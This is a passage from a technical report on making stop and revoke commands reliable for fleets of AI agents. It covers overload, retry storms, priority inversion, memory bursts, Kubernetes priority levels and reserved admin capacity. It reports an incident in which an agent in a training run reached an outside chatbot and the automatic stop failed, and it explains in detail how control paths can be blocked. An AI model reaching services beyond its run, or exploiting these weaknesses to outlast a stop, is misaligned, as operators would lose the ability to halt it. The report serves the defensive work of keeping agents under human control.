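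Checking each system in turn can also miss unfinished work. One system can correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another can correctly report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Zhu and Wang's protocol numbers each handover between systems and declares the stop complete only when every message sent has a matching record of what happened to it.

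The protocol has three possible results: the withdrawn authority can cause no further actions, some work is known to remain, or the outcome is indeterminate. A timeout never counts as success. If an outside service has no fence, no expiry time and no way to query its pending work, the result stays indeterminate, because an observer can't tell whether the service has finished or is about to act. The operator then has to decide whether to isolate the service or accept the risk.

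Lu has an independent verifier check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The agents and the software that carried out the stop cannot change the verifier's criteria or records. Verification takes time, so Lu advises stopping first and verifying afterwards when the danger is immediate. The verifier also helps people decide whether it is safe to restart, since saved instructions or altered settings could trigger the same behaviour again.

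Lu offers design patterns without measurements and acknowledges that they depend on good records. If the task records are incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks. None of these procedures undoes what has already happened. *L3M* can return an agent to an earlier point and restore the files it changed, but it cannot take back a web request. Zhu and Wang's procedure records the actions a target accepted before its fence and leaves any reversal to a separate process.

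### An alert without a stop

Someone has to give the stop command first. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that it is harder to know in time which agent to stop than to stop it.

When an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, the company's monitoring system detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, NDTV reports. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

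Staff who expect an automatic stop may assume that a run that continues did not need stopping. In that respect, an automatic stop that fails silently can be worse than none, because without one the reviewer would know that the decision was theirs. An alert should therefore show whether a stop order was sent and whether it worked. A default also helps when nobody decides. Under OpenAI's August procedure, teams pause an activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This would have ended the run about two hours earlier if the procedure applied to this alert and staff had followed it.

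OpenAI then paused some training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. This was its second pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. With Control Room, which OpenAI announced the following month, stopping a job no longer depends on the job's own code.

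## How overload delays or blocks a stop command

An orderly stop cannot begin until the stop command reaches the components that carry it out. In many deployments, the command passes through the same network, servers and databases as the agents' traffic, so heavy traffic from runaway agents can delay it.

### What a stop command shares with the agents

Agent traffic can hold up a stop order at any point on its path. Suppose an operator notices that the refund agents are looping and opens a control panel in her browser. She logs in, and the browser sends the stop order over the company network to a load balancer, which passes it to one of the panel's servers. There, a worker thread takes a database connection from a shared pool and records the group of agents as stopped. The panel then asks the cloud provider to withdraw the agents' identities, tells the gateways to refuse their requests,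 and tells a supervisor program on each agent's machine to end the processes.

| Shared resource | How agents can exhaust it | Effect on the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | Thousands of agents renew their tokens at once | The operator can't log in |
| Network | Agents move large files or repeat requests | The order arrives late or gets lost |
| Load balancer | Agents hold every available connection open | The browser can't connect |
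| Worker threads | Slow agent requests occupy them all | The order waits for a free thread |
| Connection pool | Agent requests hold every database connection | The panel can't record the stop |
| Database | Agent writes saturate the disk or hold locks | The record takes seconds or minutes to save |
| API quota | Agents use up the account's limit with the cloud provider | The provider rejects the order to withdraw identities |
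| Gateway queue | Agent requests arrive faster than the gateway can check them | Agents keep acting after the panel shows them as stopped |
| Memory on the agent's machine | A tool takes nearly all of it | The supervisor stalls or crashes |

Threads can run out while the processors are almost idle. The average number of busy threads is the request rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. If 2,000 requests a second take 50 milliseconds each, they occupy 100 threads. If the database slows down and they take 100 milliseconds each, they occupy 200. A server with 200 threads then has none left for the stop command, even though the agents are sending requests at the same rate as before.

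Quotas can also run out without warning. The AWS limit on credential requests that held back the *Sovereign Execution Broker* could also block an operator whose emergency access needs a credential from the same account. The broker ran with automatic retries turned off. With retries on, rejected requests would compete with the operator's again.

Small failure rates also add up along the path. If a stop command has to pass through eight shared resources and each independently fails 5% of the time, about a third of stop attempts fail.

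### Waiting times near full load

Waiting times rise steeply as a server approaches its capacity, even if nothing fails. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single server handles them in order at an average rate μ, with service times that vary randomly (they follow an exponential distribution). The mean time that a request spends waiting and being processed is:

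- W = 1/(μ − λ)

In the example fleet, each gateway replica can handle 125 requests a second and normally receives 100, so W is 1/25 of a second, or 40 milliseconds. The last column below applies to a stop command sent separately to all twenty replicas, which finishes only when the slowest replica has processed it.

| Load | Requests a second | Mean time | 1 in 100 takes longer than | Mean time for all twenty replicas |
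|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 ms | 0.18 s | 0.14 s |
| 90% | 112.5 | 80 ms | 0.37 s | 0.29 s |
| 95% | 118.75 | 160 ms | 0.74 s | 0.58 s |
| 99% | 123.75 | 800 ms | 3.7 s | 2.9 s |

Traffic rises by less than a quarter between the first row and the last, but the mean time rises twentyfold. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* notes that a 10% spike in traffic that is barely noticeable at 80% load can be catastrophic closer to capacity. In the example, that spike would raise the mean time from 40 to 67 milliseconds at 80% load. At 95%, it would push the load above 100%, and the queue would keep growing.

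Agent traffic often comes in bursts, which make waits longer than the formula predicts. Letting replicas share one queue makes waits shorter. Either way, a busy but stable gateway delays a stop by seconds at most, much less than the 35-second maximum that OpenAI gives for Control Room. Delays become much longer when requests arrive faster than the gateways can process them.

### Waiting times in overload

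In the earlier example of a retry storm, the software sends every request three times. The gateways then receive 6,000 requests a second but can process only 2,500, so the backlog grows by 3,500 a second. After 60 seconds, 210,000 requests are waiting. A stop command that joins the back of the queue then waits 84 seconds (210,000/2,500).

If the overload has lasted t seconds, the wait is:

- wait = t × (λ − μ)/μ = 1.4t

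Each minute the operator takes to notice the problem and decide what to do therefore adds 84 seconds to the command's wait. If she takes five minutes, the command waits another seven minutes.

The gateways also keep approving requests during the wait. In the 60-second case, they process all 210,000 earlier requests before they reach the stop command. Those requests cover about 70,000 different actions, each sent three times. If the payment system can't recognise repeats, it may pay the same refund more than once.

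Many of the agents will no longer be waiting for a reply. A server can end up handling only requests that have already timed out (samwho.dev). Suppose requests time out after five seconds and 6,000 arrive each second from the start. Every request that arrives more than about four seconds into the overload will time out before a gateway processes it, so from roughly the ninth second on, the gateways process only timed-out requests. An action may still take effect after the agent has given up on it.

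Limiting the queue shortens the wait but makes rejection likely. With room for 10,000 requests across all the replicas, an accepted stop command would wait at most four seconds. But the gateways can accept only 2,500 of every 6,000 requests, so the command has about a 42% chance of entering the queue. If each of the twenty replicas has to accept it separately, the operator needs about seven rounds of attempts on average.

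Serving the newest requests first doesn't reliably get the stop command through either, because requests that arrive after it go ahead of it. At these rates, the chance that a gateway reaches the command before newer requests pile up ahead of it is again about 42%. Otherwise, the command waits until the overload ends. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* recommends considering newest-first order when strict order doesn't matter and a backlog is delaying urgent requests.

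The queue remains after the extra load disappears. If arrivals return to 2,000 a second, the gateways have 500 requests a second of spare capacity and take seven minutes to clear the 210,000 queued requests. With four of the twenty replicas down, they would have no spare capacity and would never clear the queue.

### Retry storms

The seven-minute figure applies only if the agents' software stops repeating requests. In a retry storm, it may keep repeating them because the long waits cause new timeouts. Researchers call this a *metastable failure*, one that continues after its original cause has gone.

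*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client repeats any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge in traffic, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing and the server completed very little useful work, even though new requests had returned to 30 per step.

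Once waits exceed four steps, the client sends each request at least twice, so the server receives at least 60 requests per step and can process only 35. The server also spends time answering repeats of requests it has already completed. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, limiting retries doesn't by itself eliminate the problem. Even a limit of one retry would allow 60 requests per step.

Retries can also keep the example fleet overloaded. Its normal demand is 80% of capacity, so an average of more than 1.25 attempts per request exceeds capacity. This happens if just over a quarter of requests need one retry.

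In the simulation, lengthening the interval between successive retries removed the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to process original requests before retries, for example by keeping them in separate queues, because this avoids the delay that longer intervals add. For agents, such a rule would have to exempt stop commands, because an operator's second press of the stop button could otherwise be treated as a retry and delayed.

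*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 real failures of this kind at 11 organisations, and retries sustained more than half of them. They include two AWS outages, in September 2015 and December 2021, that affected the AWS Console, the web page where customers manage their systems. The 2021 outage lasted over nine hours and also affected authorisation services. In June 2021, a Microsoft Azure outage disrupted management operations for many services for more than 13 hours. Customers might need these tools to stop a machine or revoke a permission.

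The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because its authors searched public incident reports for them and sometimes had to infer the mechanism from thin descriptions. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by researchers at Amazon, describes metastable failures as rare and says that ordinary protections prevent or mitigate the vast majority of cloud failures. But when they do occur, they can last long enough to matter for a stop command. Outages in Huang and colleagues' sample most often lasted 4 to 10 hours.

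An overload can start with lost capacity as well as extra traffic. In an example from Huang and colleagues, background work cuts a server's capacity from 1,000 requests a second to 600. The normal load is 700, but retries double it to 1,400, and the server stays overloaded after its full capacity returns. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how one overloaded replica can fail and shift its work onto the others, which may then fail too. In the example fleet, losing five gateways overloads the other fifteen. If that overload crashed a sixth, the load on each remaining gateway would rise from 133 requests a second to 143.

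A revocation could also trigger an overload. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second but supports 3,000 because a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times its capacity. A policy store that relies on gateways to reuse its answers has the same weakness, and raising a revocation epoch can invalidate all those answers at once. The resulting rush for new grants could get ahead of a later stop command. Freezing new grants first helps only if refusing a request takes little work.

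Operators usually recover from overload by reducing the load, and they did this directly in over 55% of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied. In an agent fleet, the quickest way to reduce the load is often to stop the agents. But if the stop command has to wait in the agents' queue, the overload blocks the command that would relieve it.

### Priority inversion

A high-priority stop command still has to wait if it needs a resource that a lower-priority task is holding. This is called *priority inversion*. It often involves a lock, which gives one task exclusive use of a resource such as a database record.

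Suppose a stop order arrives while a low-priority reporting job holds the lock on the record for the refund agents. The stop order has the highest priority, but it must wait for the lock. The job needs 50 more milliseconds of processor time to finish and release the lock. Agent requests have a higher priority than the job and take up 98% of the processor, so the job takes 2.5 seconds to finish. If agent requests take up the whole processor, the job never finishes, and the stop order waits indefinitely.

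The standard remedy is priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the task holding the lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The report would then run ahead of the agents for 50 milliseconds and release the lock. An operating system can do this for its own locks, but databases usually manage theirs separately. A stop service can avoid the problem by keeping its records where no other job can lock them.

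### Memory bursts on the agent's machine

A stop command may reach the agent's machine promptly and still fail if the supervisor there can't get enough memory to act on it. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly coding agents can use memory. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 111 software engineering tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each of the 144 runs its own container with no resource limits and recorded memory and processor use every second.

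The agent program itself used a steady amount of memory, about 185 MB. The commands it ran, especially test suites and package installations, raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Memory use could change by up to 2.9 GB within a second. Readings were taken only once a second, so the exact length of these bursts is unknown, but a supervisor would get little warning of them.

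Processor use averaged 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, so memory limits how many agents can share a machine. On a machine with 128 GB, 64 agents need about 12 GB between bursts. If roughly thirty of them reached 4 GB at once, they would use up the rest. Linux would then kill a process to free memory, and that process could be the supervisor unless the operator has protected it.

Loops make this worse. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. Earlier attempts sometimes left memory in use, up to 502 MB.

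Many memory controllers run in *user space*, as ordinary programs outside the operating system's kernel. They have to receive a warning from the kernel, choose a response and write a new limit. Zheng and colleagues say that this takes tens of milliseconds, by which time a burst may have passed or the kernel may already have intervened. That delay is much shorter than a one-second burst, so it matters most when memory is nearly full. A tool allocating 3 GB a second can take another 150 MB in 50 milliseconds.

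AgentCgroup moves the response to memory shortages into the kernel. It puts each tool call in its own *control group*, a set of processes whose resources Linux can measure and limit together. When memory runs short, small programs inside the kernel slow down low-priority groups, and can freeze them if slowing them isn't enough. This avoids killing an agent and losing the context it has built up. An agent can also say in advance how much memory a command is likely to need, but the system treats this only as a hint.

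The researchers tested a prototype of AgentCgroup by replaying recorded memory use from three agent sessions at 50 times the original speed. In the first test, the sessions needed about 1,233 MB of memory but had 1,100 MB available. Without AgentCgroup, the system killed one of the three sessions. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer. In a second test, with 1,300 MB available, AgentCgroup reduced the high-priority session's 95th-percentile wait for memory by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

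This evidence is promising but early. The prototype depends on kernel changes that Linux had not yet adopted, and it was compared only with no isolation at all, so the tests don't show how much it improves on a good user-space controller. The tests also did not include a stop command. A supervisor in a high-priority group might benefit as the protected session did, but the stop order would still have to reach the machine. Once it does, Linux can kill every process in a control group at once, including any that start during the operation. This would stop background processes that outlive the harness, as long as they stay in the group.

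### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

In the OpenAI outage described earlier, a telemetry service overloaded the API servers, and engineers needed those same servers to remove it. The service made every machine run operations that took more work as the cluster grew. If the work per operation is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a cluster ten times larger produces a hundred times the load. This would explain why a test on a staging cluster the day before found nothing wrong. Before the rollout, engineers had checked how much processing and memory the service used, but not how much load it put on the API servers.

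OpenAI reports that alerts fired at 3:13 pm Pacific time and that engineers identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after engineers identified the cause, and the last recovered at 7:38, more than four hours after.

Caching hid the problem for about 20 minutes. Services could still find each other using stored network addresses, and the rollout continued. When those addresses expired, the machines had to look them up again, which added load to the control plane.

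To regain access to the API servers, engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the management interfaces to keep out new resource-intensive requests, and gave the API servers more capacity. Together, these measures restored enough access to remove the service, though OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no mechanism to guarantee access to the API servers when the data plane overloaded them, and said it would build emergency access.

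The kill switch in the Kubernetes design described earlier would have run into the same problem, because scaling an agent's pod to zero and applying a quarantine network policy both require the API server. Withdrawing the agent's cloud identity might still have worked, since it uses a different service. An agent that was already running could have continued, at least until it needed an address that had expired.

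### Google Cloud, 2 June 2019

In Google's outage, the overloaded resource was the network. Google Cloud (2019) reports that at 11:45 am Pacific time, faulty maintenance software shut down the programs that control the network in several locations at once. The network kept running without them for a few minutes. Then routes between some of the locations disappeared, and the remaining links became congested.

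Google alerted its engineers within two minutes, but their debugging tools relied on the same congested network and failed. The backup plans included travelling to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less important traffic. Engineers found the cause and halted the maintenance software at 13:01, 76 minutes after the outage began.

Congestion doesn't explain the whole delay. The shutdown had also destroyed configuration data, which engineers had to rebuild before they could restore the network. They began distributing the new configuration at 14:03, capacity started to return at 15:19, and full service resumed at 16:10. (The report's header instead gives 15:40 as the end of the incident.)

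Google's first account, *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (Treynor Sloss, 2019), was published the next day. It says that engineers quickly identified the cause of the congestion, but that the congestion then slowed the repair. The later report, which is more detailed and probably more reliable, says that the congestion slowed the diagnosis as well as the repair.

Treynor Sloss also reports that the network correctly dropped large, less urgent traffic to protect small, urgent traffic. Google therefore already had a priority system, and its engineers' tools still failed. Neither account says what priority those tools had.

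The outage affected some customer commands more than others. Administrative operations on virtual machines had an average error rate of only 1.2%, so most orders to shut down a machine would probably have gone through. But 8.4% of logins to Google's monitoring service failed, and administrative operations on its messaging service were unavailable worldwide for 15 minutes near the start of the outage and another 20 near the end.

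The effect on Cloud Endpoints, a Google service that manages access to customers' APIs, lasted much longer. From noon on 2 June until 11:30 am on 4 June, half of all attempts to send it a new configuration failed. Existing services kept handling requests under their old configuration. A customer who tried to block an agent by changing that configuration would have failed about half the time, even a day after the network had recovered. When updates began to work again, they could take up to an hour to apply, compared with less than a minute normally.

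## Reserving capacity for stop and revoke

A stop command can get through during an overload only if it goes to the front of each queue or has capacity that agents can't use. Operators can prioritize stop commands in the queues shared with agents, reserve a fixed portion of each server's capacity for them, or run a dedicated server that accepts only stop commands.

A minute into the earlier retry storm, a stop command at the back of the gateways' queue waits 84 seconds. If stop commands have priority, it moves to the front. If the gateways instead reserve 5% of their capacity for stop and revoke commands, they can process 125 of those a second and at most 2,375 agent requests. A dedicated server with the same reserved capacity would take one of the twenty replicas out of ordinary service.

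| Method | Idle capacity | What can still delay a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in a shared queue | None | Calls already under way; a wait for a connection or login before the command reaches the queue |
| Fixed share of a shared server | The share | Anything that slows or crashes the whole server |
| Dedicated server | The whole server | A database or network that it shares with the agents; its own failure |

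Operators often have to combine these methods. A dedicated server may record a stop order immediately, but the order has no effect at a gateway that is too busy to poll for changes. So each gateway also needs a small reserve of capacity for polling.

### Why priority alone can fail

Priority changes the order of waiting requests, but it doesn't free a worker that has already started a call. Suppose a server's only worker is making a 30-second call that it can't safely interrupt. A stop command that arrives at a random moment during the call waits 15 seconds on average and almost 30 at worst, even if it is first in the queue.

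More workers shorten the wait, because the command needs only one of them to become free. If 100 workers are in 30-second calls that began at random, independent moments, the first finishes after 30/101 seconds on average, or about 0.3 seconds. Extra workers help only if their calls end at different times. If a database freezes and all 100 workers start waiting for it at once, with the same 30-second timeout, they all become free at once too. A stop command that arrives during the timeout again waits 15 seconds on average.

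When calls vary in length, the average wait can be much longer than half the average call. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long call than a short one, in proportion to their lengths, and on average half of that call remains. If S is the length of a call and E means the average, a command that finds a single worker busy waits on average:

- mean residual time = E[S²]/(2E[S])

For calls of exactly 30 seconds, this gives 900/60, or 15 seconds. If 99 calls in 100 take 50 milliseconds and the other takes 30 seconds, the average call takes only 0.35 seconds, but a stop command waits 12.9 seconds on average because the worker spends 86% of its busy time in the long calls. If the long calls timed out after one second, the average wait would fall to about 0.1 seconds.

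A gateway check takes 8 milliseconds on average, and with the exponential distribution assumed earlier, the mean residual time is also 8 milliseconds. By the same formula, priority would cut the wait at a gateway in the retry storm from 84 seconds to about 8 milliseconds. This may be enough for gateways, which do short, similar checks, but it isn't enough for a harness or tool server whose workers make long calls.

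### Kubernetes API Priority and Fairness

The Kubernetes API server, which the kill switch in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* depends on, can reserve a share of its capacity for particular requests. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes this feature, which is on by default. It measures capacity in *seats*, and an ordinary request occupies one seat while it runs. A request passes through these steps:

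1. **Classification.** The server compares the request with a list of rules, called FlowSchemas, in order of precedence. The first match determines the request's priority level. A rule can match the sender, the type of operation, the type of resource and the namespace.
2. **Seats.** The server works out how many seats the request needs. A request to list a large number of objects takes more than one, in proportion to the number of objects the server expects to return.
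3. **Dispatch.** If the priority level has enough free seats, the request runs.
4. **Queueing.** Otherwise, depending on the level's settings, the server rejects the request with a 429 error or puts it in a queue. Within a level, the server treats different senders or namespaces roughly equally.

The server also adjusts each level's limit periodically, so that busy levels can borrow idle seats from others.

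Despite the name, the levels are not in a ranking where one goes ahead of another. Each has its own seats, so this is a fixed share of a shared server. Kubernetes gives the formula for a level's normal number of seats, rounded up to a whole number:

- seats for the level = total seats × the level's shares / all levels' shares

Suppose an API server has 600 seats and its existing levels have 285 shares between them. The operator adds a level with 15 shares for stop commands, which brings the total to 300 shares. The new level gets 600 × 15/300 = 30 seats, or 5% of the seats. The other levels lose seats, so a level with 100 shares falls from 211 to 200.

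Seats limit how many requests can be in progress at once, but they don't guarantee how quickly those requests finish. If a stop request takes a tenth of a second, 30 seats can process 300 a second. If a slow database makes each one take 10 seconds, the same seats can process only 3 a second. According to Kubernetes guidance, when several priority levels start rejecting requests without much change in traffic, the control plane itself may be running slowly.

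#### Borrowing

Two settings control borrowing. One sets the percentage of its seats that a level may lend, which is zero by default. The other caps how much a level may borrow, and is unset by default. A level for stop commands should lend nothing and have no cap on borrowing.

If the operator instead lets the stop level lend half of its 30 seats, agents may be using 15 of them when an emergency begins. The level can reclaim those seats at the next periodic adjustment after the server detects the new demand, but requests already running in them still have to finish. The level may therefore start the emergency with only half its reserve, and it has the same residual-time problem as priority in a shared queue.

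#### Queues within a level

The equal treatment within a level comes from *shuffle sharding*. By default, a level has 64 queues. The server uses the sender's identity to choose eight of them and puts each of that sender's requests in one of the shortest of the eight. Two senders are very unlikely to get the same eight, so one sender flooding the server almost never fills every queue that a quieter sender can use.

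This protection weakens as more senders flood the server. According to Kubernetes, the chance that heavy senders occupy all eight of a quiet sender's queues is about 1 in 4 billion with one heavy sender, 0.05% with four and 36% with sixteen. By the same calculation, the 56 looping agents in the earlier example would occupy all eight in over 99% of cases if each sent requests under its own identity. A stop command that shares a level with the agents therefore can't rely on fair queues and needs its own level.

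*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes agents that act through tool servers. A level that separates requests by sender would count all the looping agents behind one tool server as a single heavy sender. This would protect other senders, but well-behaved agents that use the same tool server would have to share its queues with the looping ones.

#### Where a stop command lands by default

The suggested configuration has six levels. Four are for health updates from worker machines, other requests from those machines, leader election among built-in controllers, and those controllers' other work. The fifth is for programs with any other service account, and the sixth is for everything else, including commands from engineers without special privileges.

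Requests from a kill switch that runs in the cluster under its own service account go to the fifth level, along with requests from the agents' tool servers. When an engineer types the same command, the request usually goes to the sixth. Neither kind of request has capacity reserved for it alone until the operator adds it.

The later steps of the stop have better protection. When someone scales an agent's deployment to zero, a built-in controller deletes the pods and the kubelet on each machine ends the containers. Both make their requests at priority levels that ordinary pods don't share. An operator mainly has to protect the initial scaling request, by adding a rule for the kill switch's account with a precedence number below 9000, the number for the general service account rule.

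That rule has to identify the kill switch by its account. FlowSchemas don't examine the content of a request, so they can't distinguish scaling a deployment to zero from scaling it up. Any program that obtains the account's credentials can use the reserved seats for either.

#### Exempt requests

Some requests skip the limits. The server immediately runs any request from the administrators' group, system:masters, and operators can exempt other requests too. Exemption is useful for break-glass access, but it doesn't reserve capacity for a stop command. Exempt requests still use processor time and memory, and this feature doesn't limit how many can run at once.

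The Kubernetes documentation includes an example that exempts health checks sent by callers without credentials. This stops other traffic from crowding out the checks, but it also lets a hostile party send them in any volume. An agent that found an administrator's credential could send more harmful requests in any volume too. A level with its own seats is usually safer for automated stop commands, because a fault in the stop service can use up only that level's seats and any it borrows.

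The limits also do not cover long-running requests, such as remote commands in a container and continuous log reading. For security reasons, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* denies its agents permission to run remote commands, which also closes part of this gap.

#### Requests that trigger other requests

A stop request can get stuck even when it has its own seat. Before making a change, the API server may ask an outside service called a webhook to approve it, and the webhook may send its own request back to the API server. If that second request lands in a priority level with no free seats, the stop request holds its seat while waiting for an answer that can't arrive. Kubernetes warns that this can cause priority inversion or a deadlock.

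It suggests putting the secondary requests in a higher level than the original request or exempting them. Avoiding the webhook is simpler for stop commands. The admission policies in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* run inside the API server, so they don't need a second request.

### Reserves in databases and operating systems

Database administrators have a similar problem when applications use every connection and nobody can log in to stop the queries responsible. The main database products have offered reserved connections for administrators for years. Linux has similar reserves for memory and processor time.

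| System | Default reserve | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 3 connections | Superusers | Doesn't reserve processing or memory |
| SQL Server | 1 connection with some resources | Members of the sysadmin role | Refuses a second administrator |
| MySQL | 1 extra connection | Accounts with an administrative privilege | Doesn't reserve processing or memory |
| Linux, memory | Up to 8 MB | Processes with administrative rights | Too small for many supervisor programs |
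| Linux, processor | 5% of each second | All ordinary programs | Agents share it |

#### PostgreSQL

According to PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication*, a server typically allows 100 connections and keeps the last three for superusers, who have unrestricted rights. Administrators can also reserve connections just before those three for accounts with a particular role, but the default is to reserve none.

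Suppose an operator sets the second reserve to five. Ordinary accounts can then take 92 connections. The next five are open only to superusers and accounts with the role, and the last three only to superusers. The stop service could use the five, leaving three for people to use if it goes wrong. Both settings take effect only when the server starts, so an operator can't add a reserve during an emergency without restarting it.

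Reserved capacity doesn't help if everyone can use it. In *superuser_reserved_connections and max_connections*, a discussion on the pgsql-admin mailing list, someone reports many errors about reaching the maximum number of connections at a site where all users were superusers, so the three reserved connections were open to all of them. This is one more reason an agent's database account should never have superuser rights.

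#### SQL Server

Microsoft's *Diagnostic connection for database administrators* describes a reserved SQL Server connection with its own network port and a small amount of guaranteed resources, for use when the server no longer responds to standard connections. An administrator can use it to find the sessions causing trouble and end them with the KILL command.

To guarantee those resources, SQL Server allows one such connection at a time and rejects a second. It also blocks parallel queries on the connection, and Microsoft advises against running heavy ones. By default, the connection works only from the server itself, so an administrator elsewhere must first log in to that machine. On clusters, the connection is off by default. In Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's hosted version, a background process usually occupies the connection, and customers can't use it.

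KILL may fail even with the connection open. The administrator's own session can get stuck behind an internal lock. KILL also needs a worker, and if none is free, the administrator may have to end several other sessions first. Microsoft tells administrators to check afterwards that the target session has ended, and warns that a restart may be the only option.

#### MySQL

MySQL reserves one connection above its normal limit for accounts with an administrative privilege, according to MySQL's *Connection Interfaces*. Since early 2019 it has also offered a separate administrative port, which MySQL's *Contribution by Facebook* attributes to code from Facebook.

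According to MySQL's *Administrative Connection Management*, the administrative port exists only if someone configures it before the server starts. By default, one thread accepts connections on both the ordinary and administrative ports, so a flood of ordinary connection attempts could delay an administrator. Another setting gives the administrative port its own thread.

MySQL sets no limit on administrative connections. Vidyadhar (2020), in *Provide option to restrict number of connection on administrative interface*, asked for one. Each connection normally has its own thread and takes memory, so a faulty monitoring tool with the right privilege could open enough of them to exhaust the server. SQL Server allows only one administrative connection, so a stuck session can keep every other administrator out. A small fixed number, as in PostgreSQL, avoids both problems, although PostgreSQL doesn't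 reserve any processing for those connections.

#### Linux

The Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/vm/* describes a memory reserve for processes with administrative rights. The default is the smaller of 3% of free memory and 8 MB, which should be enough for an administrator to log in and kill a process. Linux can also be set not to allocate programs more memory than it has. Under that stricter setting, the administrator may be unable to log in unless someone has enlarged the reserve.

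Sysctl Explorer's *admin_reserve_kbytes*, which reproduces the kernel's text, bases the minimum on the programs needed for recovery, which are a login service, a command shell and a tool for listing or killing processes. A supervisor for agents may need far more. Zheng and colleagues measured an agent program at about 185 MB, and a supervisor that large wouldn't fit in 8 MB. Operators should measure how much memory their own supervisor uses while it carries out a stop, then protect that much for its control group.

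Linux also limits *real-time* tasks, which normally run ahead of all ordinary programs. By default, they can use at most 950 milliseconds of each second, which leaves 5% of processor time for everything else. This lets an administrator log in and end a real-time task that goes into an endless loop. A supervisor could therefore run as a real-time task, ahead of the agents, and an administrator could still stop it if it looped. But the 5% alone doesn't protect a supervisor that runs as an ordinary program, because the agents' tools are ordinary programs too and can compete for the same time.

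### Sizing the reserve for the worst moment

The size of the reserve should depend on the worst moment, when the operator may have to stop every agent at once. A reserve of 125 commands a second is far larger than average use requires, since an operator might revoke only two or three grants on a normal day.

If the operator revokes all 2,000 agents individually at 125 a second, the process takes 16 seconds. The average agent waits 8 seconds to be revoked, so at the normal rate of one action a second each, the agents take about 16,000 more actions. Gateways that poll for revocations would add further delay. Revoking the busiest agents first helps a lot, because revoking the 56 looping agents would take less than half a second.

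Finishing N commands within T seconds requires reserving capacity for N/T commands a second. To revoke 2,000 agents separately within 5 seconds, the operator would have to reserve 400 requests a second, or 16% of the gateways' capacity.

Raising the fleet's revocation epoch revokes every agent with a single write, so the design of the command matters more than the size of the reserve. A system that can only revoke agents one by one needs a large reserve and is still slow, while a system with group epochs needs very little. Operators can't always choose a convenient group in advance, so the control plane should also accept a list of agent identifiers. A list of 2,000 16-byte identifiers takes up 32 KB and fits easily into one request.

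Other requests arrive at the same moment. If 30 engineers open the control panel when the alert fires, and each page makes 20 requests, those 600 requests would use up 4.8 seconds of the reserve before anyone has issued a stop. Dashboards should therefore have separate capacity, and so should the new grants that agents request after an epoch change. Tools that need a narrow grant to finish a job safely should be able to use the reserve, but there should be far fewer of them.

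The reserve may also have shrunk by then. With five of the twenty gateways down, 5% of the remaining capacity handles about 94 commands a second, so 2,000 revocations take 21 seconds. A dedicated server would still handle 125 a second, but it would handle none if it was one of the five, so it needs at least one spare.

### Constant-work designs

A system that is idle for months and then receives thousands of revocations in a second is hard to size and even harder to trust. A *constant-work* design does the same amount of work in an emergency as in normal operation, so its workload doesn't surge.

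In the example, the control plane could keep a table with one row per agent, containing a 16-byte identifier and an 8-byte epoch. For 2,000 agents, the table is 48 KB. Every 5 seconds, each gateway fetches the whole table and replaces its old copy, even if nothing has changed. Twenty gateways make 4 fetches a second and transfer about 190 KB a second. Revoking one agent changes one row and revoking all of them changes 2,000, but the number of fetches and the amount of data stay the same.

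A design that pushes each revocation to the gateways has almost no work to do when few agents are being revoked. But if the operator revokes all 2,000 agents separately, the system has to deliver 40,000 messages to the twenty gateways, probably while the network is already busy, and track and resend any that fail. If each gateway instead fetches the full table, a gateway that misses one fetch gets everything it needs from the next.

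The routine fetches also test the path every 5 seconds, whereas a path used only in emergencies can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. If a certificate expires or a firewall change blocks the path, the fetches fail, and operators can repair the fault before they need to stop anything.

Because each gateway holds the full table, an epoch change doesn't cause a burst of lookups to the policy store. Agents may still request new grants all at once, as described earlier, so constant work at the gateways doesn't keep load constant across the whole system.

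The operator's own commands are another exception. Writing 2,000 separate changes to the table takes 16 seconds, so the operator still needs group commands and reserved capacity for them.

Routine traffic grows with the fleet. For a million agents, the table would be 24 MB, and the same twenty gateways would transfer 96 MB a second, nearly all of it unchanged. Operators could reduce this traffic by assigning agents to particular gateways, so that each gateway fetches only its part of the table, or by keeping the table for teams instead of individual agents. Fetching less often would also reduce traffic but would lengthen the revocation delay.

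### Idle cost, urgent labels and floods

#### Idle cost

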